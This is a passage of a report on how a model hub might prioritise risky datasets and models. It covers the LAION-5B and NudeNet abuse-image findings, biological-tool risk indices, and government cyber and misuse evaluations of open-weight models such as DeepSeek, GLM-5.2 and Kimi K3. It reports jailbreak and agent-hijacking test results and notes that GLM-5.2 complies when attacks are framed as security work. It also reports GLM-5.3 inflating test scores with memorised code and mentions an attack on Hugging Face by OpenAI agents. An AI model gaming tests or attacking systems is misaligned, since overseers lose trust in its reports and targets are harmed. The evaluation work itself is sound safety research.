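Researchers at MIT and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, have developed a method for checking whether a model could produce sexual images of children. The method doesn't involve prompting the model, so the audit creates no illegal pictures. If it proves reliable across many kinds of model, a hub could use it to check the models behind its Spaces as well as those people download. Until then, a monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model will undress adults, the data its maker used, or requests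 like the 53 or so that AI Forensics' decoys received.

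## Datasets: LAION-5B and other collections with illegal or abusive content

A dataset can be high-risk because of what it contains or because of what a model learns from it. Sexual images of children are illegal in most jurisdictions (Axios, 2023, *Child abuse images found in AI training data*), so a collection that includes them is a problem even if nobody trains a model on it. A collection of detailed answers to harmful requests may be legal, but a model trained on it can learn to answer such requests. The same concern applies to laboratory data on dangerous viruses and to small sets of photographs used to train an adapter on one woman's face.

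Monitors can find known illegal images by comparing files with lists that child-protection organisations keep. No such list exists for data that teaches harmful skills, so someone has to read the data or test a model trained on it.

### 5.8 billion links

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a project that copies large parts of the public web. Each of its roughly 5.8 billion entries has an image link, a caption and a few other details, such as LAION's estimate of how likely the image is to be explicit. LAION did not distribute the images, so anyone training a model on the dataset had to download them from the original websites, as Stability AI did with parts of it for Stable Diffusion.

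A hub that scanned a dataset like LAION-5B would find only text and web addresses. To check the images, it would have to download them from sites that may have changed or disappeared since LAION collected the links.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal images before publication, using keywords and a classifier, but some people in the field suspected that the filters had missed some. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group studying online abuse, said the evidence had remained anecdotal. People couldn't legally go looking for such images, and anyone who came across one had to report it.

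Thiel's project began in September 2023 with a tip from a researcher who had noticed suspicious words in the image descriptions, according to Fortune (2023). The researcher had already tried and failed to get someone to act. None of the links in the tip matched a known abuse image, but Thiel kept looking for a better way to search.

### How Stanford searched the dataset

The search relied on two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like, so it stays much the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, compares the perceptual hashes of pictures with those of known abuse images.

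Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepted five links a second by default. Checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken about 37 years, so Thiel's team started with the entries most likely to contain abuse, judging by their captions and LAION's own ratings. PhotoDNA fetched each picture and reported any match, without Stanford downloading it. The team sent the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may legally examine such material. C3P staff looked at the pictures and removed false matches.

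The team then used the confirmed images to find others. LAION had described each picture as a list of numbers, and pictures of similar subjects had similar lists, so the team searched for the entries closest to each confirmed image. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches in one part of the dataset led to 2,773 similar entries. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA identified 88 of them, or about one in 22.

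PhotoDNA can't recognise images that nobody has reported before. For those, the team used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to estimate whether each picture showed abuse, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. The team also compared cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, without having to fetch any pictures.

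The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse content. Specialists still had to view some of it, because neither a hash match nor a classifier score was enough to confirm what an image showed.

### 3,226 suspected images, 1,008 verified

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on December 20, 2023, describes a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations verified 1,008, according to 404 Media. These figures count dataset entries, and some images appeared more than once.

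The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about 0.6 percent of the dataset's 5.8 billion entries, though the team chose the part where it expected to find the most CSAM. The 1,008 is therefore not an estimate for the whole dataset.

The report called its total a "significant undercount". According to IT World Canada, this was because the lists of known images are incomplete, some pictures had gone offline, Thiel's team didn't have LAION's original copies, and classifiers make mistakes. About 30 percent of the links the team checked no longer worked. Some of those pictures may have been online when developers downloaded their training data, so a model could have learned from images that no later search can find.

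Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30 percent higher. His "gut feeling" was that it could be two to five times what the team had found. That would be roughly 2,000 to 5,000 entries if he meant the verified figure, or 6,000 to 16,000 if he meant the suspected one.

### LAION withdraws and cleans the dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M, on December 19, the day before the report came out. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, since an earlier warning would have let LAION stop distributing the links sooner. But even then, LAION could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded. It could only urge their owners to delete them or remove the suspect links.

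Cleaning the dataset was harder than deleting a few thousand lines. Thiel pointed out that a repository with a public change history would show exactly which links its owner had removed, so anyone could use the correction as a list of abuse images.

LAION solved most of this problem by removing far more than the suspect links. On August 30, 2024, it released two versions of Re-LAION-5B, which leave out about 65 million and about 176 million of the original entries. Suspected abuse links make up about one in 29,000 of the entries missing from the larger version, and a smaller share of those missing from the other. People with an old copy can delete every entry missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

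To find the suspect links, LAION compared hashes it had computed in early 2023 with lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. It didn't open any of the links.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

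Stanford's short list produced the most matches because the team had made it by searching LAION-5B. The charities' much longer lists still added at least 522 links that Stanford's did not cover, so dataset makers have good reason to use several lists. Thiel said that LAION could have excluded every known abuse image at the start if it had worked with a child-safety organisation.

LAION overstates its case when it calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to abuse images known to its partners and argues that this refutes claims of many thousands. LAION matched images by exact hashes, so it would have missed resized copies of known images, and its partners' lists contain only images they had already found. LAION also reasons that about 1,228 of the links were probably dead, because Stanford had verified only 1,008. But Stanford had more than 2,000 further suspected instances that nobody had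 verified, and some of those links may still have worked.

Hugging Face hosts both new versions as gated datasets, so applicants must state their affiliation and accept that the data may still contain explicit or disturbing material. LAION therefore has a record of who has the new versions, but not of who still has the old one.

### Did the illegal images teach the model?

The Stanford group thought the images were probably influencing what AI tools could generate, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel's study measured how much of this material was in the dataset, although its abstract describes the study as an attempt to measure how large a part such material played in training. Estimating the images' effect would require comparing models trained with and without them.

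Thiel suggested that much of the first Stable Diffusion models' ability to produce illegal images came from training on both explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children, since image models are good at combining things they have seen separately. If he is right, a developer could remove every illegal image from the training data and still end up with a model able to produce new ones. He therefore recommended larger changes, such as leaving out either explicit images or images of children altogether.

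A clean result from a hash search is weak evidence that a model trained on the data is safe. The illegal images still matter because they show real children, some of whom appear in the dataset more than once, and each new download repeats the abuse whether or not a model learns anything from the images.

Thiel considered the models the greater danger, and recommended withdrawing those based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures. By the end of December 2023, he knew of no hub that had acted against them. LAION had withdrawn its datasets within a day, but thousands of derivatives remained available.

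### What hash matching cannot see

An abuse image enters a hash list only after someone has reported it and a specialist has examined it. Hash matching therefore misses new images, including those newly generated by AI. A classifier can detect some of them, but it also makes mistakes, and a person with legal permission has to check its results. A hub that has matched its datasets against known abuse images has ruled out only those images.

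The lists that Stanford and LAION used also cover only children. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION-5B contained many intimate pictures that their subjects had probably never meant to publish, such as a nude photograph someone had taken in a mirror. If the person in such a picture is an adult, no list of child abuse images will include it. If the person's age is unclear, even a specialist may be unable to classify it.

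Pictures can also be harmful without being sexual. While LAION was cleaning the dataset, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. The pictures were legal, so no hash list would have included them. LAION could confirm only some of the 399 but removed every link that matched its data.

### NudeNet: six years in circulation

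Hash matching works well on known images, but only if someone runs it on the dataset. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image-hosting services and adult pornography sites, which researchers use to train programs to detect nudity. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it had found nearly 680 images in NudeNet known or suspected to be child sexual abuse material or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims already known to the authorities or C3P.

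Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had offered the dataset publicly for about six years, since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. If those 50 are typical, researchers on about 65 projects handled the images, probably without knowing that some were illegal.

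A monitor would have had no reason to suspect misuse of the dataset. Its purpose was respectable, its users were mostly researchers, and the resulting classifier could help platforms remove abusive images. The dataset's popularity didn't expose the problem either. Stanford's findings about LAION-5B had been in the news for over a year before C3P announced its own. C3P called such cases "largely preventable", which is reasonable for the images already on its lists.

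C3P sent a removal notice, and the images it had identified are no longer available from Academic Torrents, but researchers still have their existing copies. C3P's search didn't cover previously unknown material, so its count of 680 is another minimum.

C3P recommended that sites distributing datasets give users a way to report illegal content, and that university ethics boards ask researchers where their data came from. The ethics boards' questions would reach researchers who got their data elsewhere, such as a student who copied a dataset from a colleague's hard drive.

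### Datasets that teach harmful behaviour

Text datasets can be dangerous without containing anything illegal. For example, models trained on the datasets that Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored tend to refuse fewer requests.

Unlike a model, a dataset is static, so a moderator can read a sample of it, which would often show what a model could learn from the data. A list of harmful requests with no answers is mainly useful for testing. If the list pairs each request with a refusal, a developer can use it to make a model safer. If it pairs them with full answers, someone could use it to make a model less safe, but researchers also need such answers to build filters that recognise them.

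Download counts don't distinguish safety testing from training a model to answer harmful requests. Safety researchers load sets of harmful requests repeatedly because every new model needs testing. If 100 research groups each ran a nightly automatic test that downloaded the same dataset, they would add about 3,000 downloads a month. Someone training a model to answer those requests would add one, and thousands of people might then download that model. Ranking datasets by downloads would therefore put the standard safety tests at the top.

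Wang and colleagues used one such collection to test image models. If a hub removed every dataset containing harmful requests, that kind of monitoring would be harder.

A file published as a test set can also be used for training, a risk that led Sokhansanj to avoid the well-known test sets. A highly regarded test set could therefore be part of a harmful model's training data, and its page would not show this.

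Restricting access can help when the answers are the dangerous part of a dataset. A hub could ask the uploader to keep the requests public and gate the answers, since most people testing whether models refuse need only the requests. The uploader would then know who had asked for the answers.

### Tracing a model back to its data

A list of the models trained on a dataset would be the best evidence of what people do with it. Hugging Face lets uploaders name their training data in a machine-readable dataset tag, but few do. Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, collected data on 159,132 models in February 2023. Only 22,572 of them, about 14 percent, had a dataset tag.

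Uploaders sometimes name their data elsewhere on the page, so the researchers also read 389 model cards, chosen from the most downloaded models for each type of task. Of these, 226 (58 percent, although the paper's summary gives 61) had some information about training data, but only 143 of the 226 used the tag. If uploaders of all models skipped the tag at the same rate, about 22 percent of all models would disclose something about their training data, but less popular models probably have poorer descriptions.

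Of the 389 cards, 72 mentioned data without linking to it, so those disclosures were of little use. A follow-up study, *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use* (Nardone, Canfora and Di Penta, 2026), compared 2023 with 2024 and found that disclosure was still limited.

Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Counting downloads instead of models gives popular models more weight.

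| What the researchers measured | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a dataset tag (Pepe and colleagues) | February 2023 | 14% |
| Much-downloaded models with any information about their data (Pepe and colleagues) | February 2023 | 58% |
| Downloads going to models with available training data (Longpre and colleagues) | 2022 | 79% |
| The same measure (Longpre and colleagues) | 2025 | 39% |

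Popular models are easier to trace to their training data than obscure ones, but even they have become harder to trace. The models a monitor would most like to trace may be even harder. Few of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues flagged listed any training data, though many were compressed copies whose uploaders had done no training.

Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) found the same gaps when they tried to map the links between 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets on Hugging Face. One OpenAI model with 5.8 million downloads had an almost empty model card. For 7,258 models, Hugging Face's API didn't return the information, nearly always because users had to accept terms first. Such gating can limit who gets a model while making it harder for outsiders to check automatically where the model came from.

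The datasets' own pages have similar problems. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had cards with every section that Hugging Face suggests filled in, compared with 7.9 percent of datasets with no downloads.

An uploader's disclosure can also be incomplete or false. Someone who fine-tunes a model may name only the data used for that step, so a monitor would need to trace the model back to its original developer to learn about the rest. Someone who trained on illegal images is unlikely to say so, and a hub can't easily check a claim that a model was trained only on harmless data.

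Stanford could examine the training data behind Stable Diffusion because LAION had published it. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders couldn't inspect their data. LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. The Stanford study supports this, but NudeNet was open for about six years before C3P reported what was in it. Developers could also conclude from LAION's experience that publishing data invites scrutiny, and so publish less. The fall in disclosure is consistent with that, although companies also have commercial and copyright reasons to keep their training data private.

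## Capability tests: biological tools and government evaluations of open models

People misuse abusive image models every day, so monitors looking for them have evidence to work with. AI Forensics' decoy Spaces received hundreds of abusive requests in a single week. Other artifacts could contribute to much rarer and worse events, such as a deliberate epidemic or an attack that shuts down a hospital network. If monitors waited for recorded misuse before ranking these artifacts, they might be too late to prevent the first disaster.

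### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Suppose harmful events of some kind happen at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in *T* years is then e^(−λ*T*). Setting that probability at 5 percent gives the highest rate that a quiet period leaves open at the usual 95 percent confidence:

λ = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

Five years without an event are compatible with a rate of 0.6 events a year, or one every 20 months. Ruling out a rate of one event a century would take about 300 years without an event. These figures also assume a constant rate, which is optimistic because newer models are more capable and more people have them.

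Early attempts to misuse open models may also go unnoticed. In 2026 it emerged that people had used Anthropic's Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could ban and report the accounts only because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

Without a record, researchers have to build an estimate from parts. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, did this for biological attacks in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Its model has six parameters, which include the number of people with the resources and intent to carry out an attack, the chances of technical and operational success, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. The researchers drew on past cases, comparable events in other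 fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews.

If a risk model multiplies six estimates and each is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 64. The approach is more useful for ranking than for predicting, because it separates the steps that an AI tool could make easier from those it couldn't. A capability test can help estimate the chance of technical success, but not how many people want to carry out an attack.

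### Scoring 57 biological tools

Biological tools are AI models that analyse or design things like proteins. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) said that these tools could speed up work on drugs and vaccines, but that people could also repurpose them to cause harm. She described them as a different kind of threat from language models. One difference is that users usually supply data instead of a request in words, so a filter has no stated purpose to check.

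GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argued that evaluating a tool by using it to design a new virus and then testing the result would probably be too dangerous and too costly. A successful test would also produce new knowledge about biological weapons, which makes it worse than checking whether a chatbot can repeat what is already known. GovAI suggested that governments start by regularly surveying the published literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities.

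In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a ranking called the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. They narrowed the field to 57 state-of-the-art tools. According to Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index assesses whether each tool can do something an attacker would want, how well developed it is, and how easily someone can get it.

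RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* placed 13 of 57 tools (23 percent) in its top band, Red, which indicates high concern. Another 15 were Amber, meaning they should be assessed case by case, and the remaining 29 were in neither band. The 57 were leading tools, so the share rated Red would probably be much lower among all biological tools.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 reported that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5 percent) were fully open. If availability counted towards the band, the scoring explains part of that share, because open tools would have been more likely to be rated Red. This is still the most important number in the index for a hub, because nobody can recall these eight tools from the people who already have them.

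Manlangit and colleagues point out that the index doesn't name the tools. This avoids handing attackers a list, but a hub's moderators also can't use the ranking to find the 13 tools or their mirrors. The researchers who made the index could solve this by giving the names privately to the platforms that host the tools.

The ranking will also age quickly. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static" and is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, that it plans to update continuously. Automated web searches would find new tools, and a language model specialised in the subject would process their technical descriptions to prioritise them for expert review. RAND would publish summaries and give the detailed assessments to trusted government users. Developers could use a separate calculator to estimate the risk of their own tools, although RAND says it would not work as a safety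 certificate.

Software that reads technical descriptions would probably work better on biological tools than on image models. Scientists have professional reasons to describe their tools accurately, whereas someone uploading a deepfake adapter may have reasons to hide its purpose. The software would still miss tools that nobody has written about.

### Risk levels for biological data

A biological tool's abilities depend heavily on its training data, so some researchers want to control the most sensitive data before anyone builds a tool with it. In 2026 a group including Jassi Pannu, of Johns Hopkins University, proposed Biosecurity Data Levels in the journal Science. The levels resemble the biosafety levels that set laboratory precautions. Most biological data would stay open, but access rules for the small part most useful for causing harm would get stricter with each level.

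The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, proposed a similar system for the tools themselves. Its framework for managed access includes risk levels, tiers of access, and ways to verify that an applicant is legitimate. A system for data would need the same three parts.

Hubs' existing gating would enforce such levels poorly, because a graduate student who uploads a dataset can't easily check whether an applicant works at a real laboratory. A hub could instead accept credentials from universities or a national authority. It would also need outside help to assign the levels, since its own staff are unlikely to know which measurements matter.

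Risk levels would be most useful for data that scientists haven't published yet, because withdrawing a dataset doesn't retrieve the copies, as LAION found with its image links. Levels could also become outdated if a developer combined several harmless-looking datasets or found a new use for an old one.

The main drawback of restricting data is that it hinders legitimate research. Scientists check one another's work by reusing data, and those in poorer countries may find it harder to satisfy an access committee. The proposal is easier to defend if committees restrict only a small part of the data, rather than anything that mentions a disease.

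### The NTIA's advice

Governments must also choose between restricting general-purpose models early and waiting for evidence. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to study open-weight models. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

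The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, so it advised the government to monitor the models. Officials would collect and evaluate evidence about the models' risks and act if the risks became serious enough, possibly by restricting access to some models. The agency focused on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models and other technology. Kilcher and his critics had also argued about marginal risk when they disagreed over how much GPT-4chan added to GPT-J.

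Monitoring works best when harm builds up gradually, as it does with fake nudes or spam. It protects less well against a rare catastrophe, because the weights will have been on thousands of computers for months before there is evidence of danger. The NTIA's approach can still work if officials test models early enough and use closed models to predict what open ones will soon be able to do.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but his administration kept the NTIA's reluctance to restrict open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI is also responsible for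 assessing the adoption of foreign AI. This is a narrower form of monitoring than the NTIA had in mind, and no agency appears to have published thresholds that would trigger a restriction.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, CBS News reported. The companies accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need them too. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on its servers, it used open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of the work.

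### CAISI tests DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private tests that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. The comparison covered capability, resistance to misuse and adoption, which few evaluations report together.

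| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best |
| Overtly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for the US reference models |
| Agents following malicious instructions planted by an attacker | 12 times as likely with DeepSeek's most secure model as with leading US models |
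| Downloads of DeepSeek models | Up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented DeepSeek's lower capability as a weakness. For misuse risk, lower capability is partly reassuring, because a model that solves fewer cyber tasks is less useful to an attacker. The jailbreak result, however, is a reason for more concern. CAISI didn't combine the findings into a single risk score, so readers have to decide how much a weaker model's willingness to help matters.

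The hijacking tests measured a separate danger, that an attacker could trick an AI agent into acting against its user, for instance by sending the user's login details to someone else. A company choosing a model for its staff needs to know the result, but the tests don't measure how much the model would help a criminal who runs it.

Adoption is the hardest of the three to interpret. A rise of nearly 1,000 percent means almost 11 times as many downloads, starting from the month DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. The figure comes from download counts on model-sharing platforms and has the same weaknesses as those counts, but it supports the general claim that Chinese open models spread quickly in 2025.

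### Measuring a lag in months

CAISI later began to express capability as a time lag. It borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The models are the students and the test tasks are the questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

*p*(*i*, *j*) = σ(θ(*i*) − δ(*j*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

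Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI converts the abilities into a points scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It then looks for the American model with a similar score and counts the months between the two releases.

In May 2026 CAISI published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800 points against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was closest in ability to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only about two months.

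CAISI's estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included two that developers could not have used in training. A hub that relied on the scores in developers' model cards could therefore easily overestimate what a model can do, though in this case the error would have made the hub more cautious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar comparison in July 2026, but only for cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), which AISI considered candidates for the most capable open model.

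The first set of tests had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks a technically minded beginner could solve to tasks for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

The second set used simulated computer networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. The main one is a corporate network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier.

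AISI concluded from these results that leading open models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the simulated network must be longer than 7 months, because it did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. The 4 to 7 month estimate describes the best open model, which is the one that matters for a warning.

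| Open model | Test | Estimated lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several fields | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | under 7 months |

The two governments' estimates of GLM-5.2's cyber ability agree closely, which makes both more credible. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The step count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for one step or because it lost track of a long plan.

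AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A government that followed the NTIA's advice could also use the figure to estimate how long a dangerous ability seen in a closed model will take to appear in a downloadable one.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber capabilities, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made an unusually large advance two months before GLM-5.2 came out. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon make a similar advance.

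One full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, so a weaker but cheaper model could be the greater practical threat for attacks that need only one success in many tries.

### What GLM-5.2 would agree to do

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding any filter, which is close to the setup a member of the public would have. The model refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests it was given. Publicly known jailbreaks did not help much and often made the model's answers less detailed.

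GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing attack code, without the malicious framing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the model also refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit. The model may mainly react to how someone describes the task. If so, a criminal could get help by presenting an attack as ordinary security work.

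GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI graded these answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the results don't show how useful the answers would be. DualChem, a newer chemistry benchmark, does grade accuracy. The data company Scale AI developed it with CAISI, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 models were tested on its 600 questions and typically answered half correctly, with the best at about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

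### Tests since July 2026

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. They released their findings on July 23, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

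Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks autonomously if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. This conclusion is suitably cautious because the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for mistakes that could expose an attacker, and a deliberate route to the goal. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, whereas the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

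Only testing before release leaves time to act on the results. Moonshot could still have delayed publication if the result had been alarming, but four days is very little time, and neither institute had announced what result would justify a delay.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that Irregular, an AI security company, ran the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks and that it completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen an open model do better. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models and put it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

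Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws deliberately inserted into open-source programs. A model that has memorised the original program can find the changes by comparing the two versions. Code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs the memorised code only supported a finding the model had already made, so it would be wrong to discard all of them. But memorised code would not help an attacker find an unknown flaw in a company's private software.

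The testing company Vals found a smaller difference between open and closed models. Across its two simulated business networks, a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model about 81 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cited WIRED. The gap was wider in the harder network, where DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27. Easier tests tend to shrink the difference between capable models, so results from different testers can't be compared without knowing how hard each test was.

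### Which models get tested

These evaluations covered a few of the strongest open models out of the millions on Hugging Face. Starting with the strongest is sensible, since a small or outdated model is unlikely to cause a rare disaster that a stronger one could not. Testing more models would take expert time to build realistic tests and check the results, and running the largest ones requires powerful hardware. The price of compute is a smaller obstacle. At AISI's estimated prices, ten attempts at the simulated network with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $12.

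A more serious omission is that CAISI did not test any uncensored derivative of GLM-5.2. It tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, so its results are a minimum for what users could get from the model. This may matter little in cyber, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack-coding tasks. It matters more in biology, where the original model refused some requests that an uncensored derivative might answer.

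Testing one or two of the most widely copied uncensored derivatives of each leading model would fill much of this gap. The results could also be applied to compressed copies, but derivatives trained on new specialist data would need their own tests, because that training may have added abilities the original lacked.

### Old weights, new tools

A model's capability score depends on the tools and instructions used in the test. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. Attackers have more time to experiment with the weights, which remain available.

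Further training can make a much larger difference. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to additional training, according to *实测GLM-5.3* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Japan's AI Safety Institute then found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai has far more money and expertise than a hobbyist, so this doesn't show that a hobbyist could do the same, but a well-funded criminal group or a government could attempt it with weights that have been public since June.

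General-purpose AI agents could make existing biological tools more dangerous by operating them for people who lack the specialist knowledge this has usually required. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considered the combination of agents and biological tools in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). A tool that the Global Risk Index rated Amber in 2025 partly because it was hard to use might deserve Red once such agents are common.

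Evaluators could handle this by dating each score, recording the tools they used, and retesting important old models when better methods of training or operating them appear. If a model proves more dangerous on the retest, hospitals and software companies could use the result to decide which attacks to prepare for, and a hub could use it to decide which mirrors and derivatives to examine first.

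## The signals compared and combined

A hub that wanted to examine its riskiest artifacts first would need several signals, because each misses cases that another can find. Its staff would also need to know how each signal can mislead them.

| Signal | What it observes | Potential or record? | How it can mislead | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for certain files | Neither, only reach | Scripts inflate the count, and copies divide it between pages | HiddenLayer judged the fake OpenAI model's 244,000 downloads almost certainly inflated |
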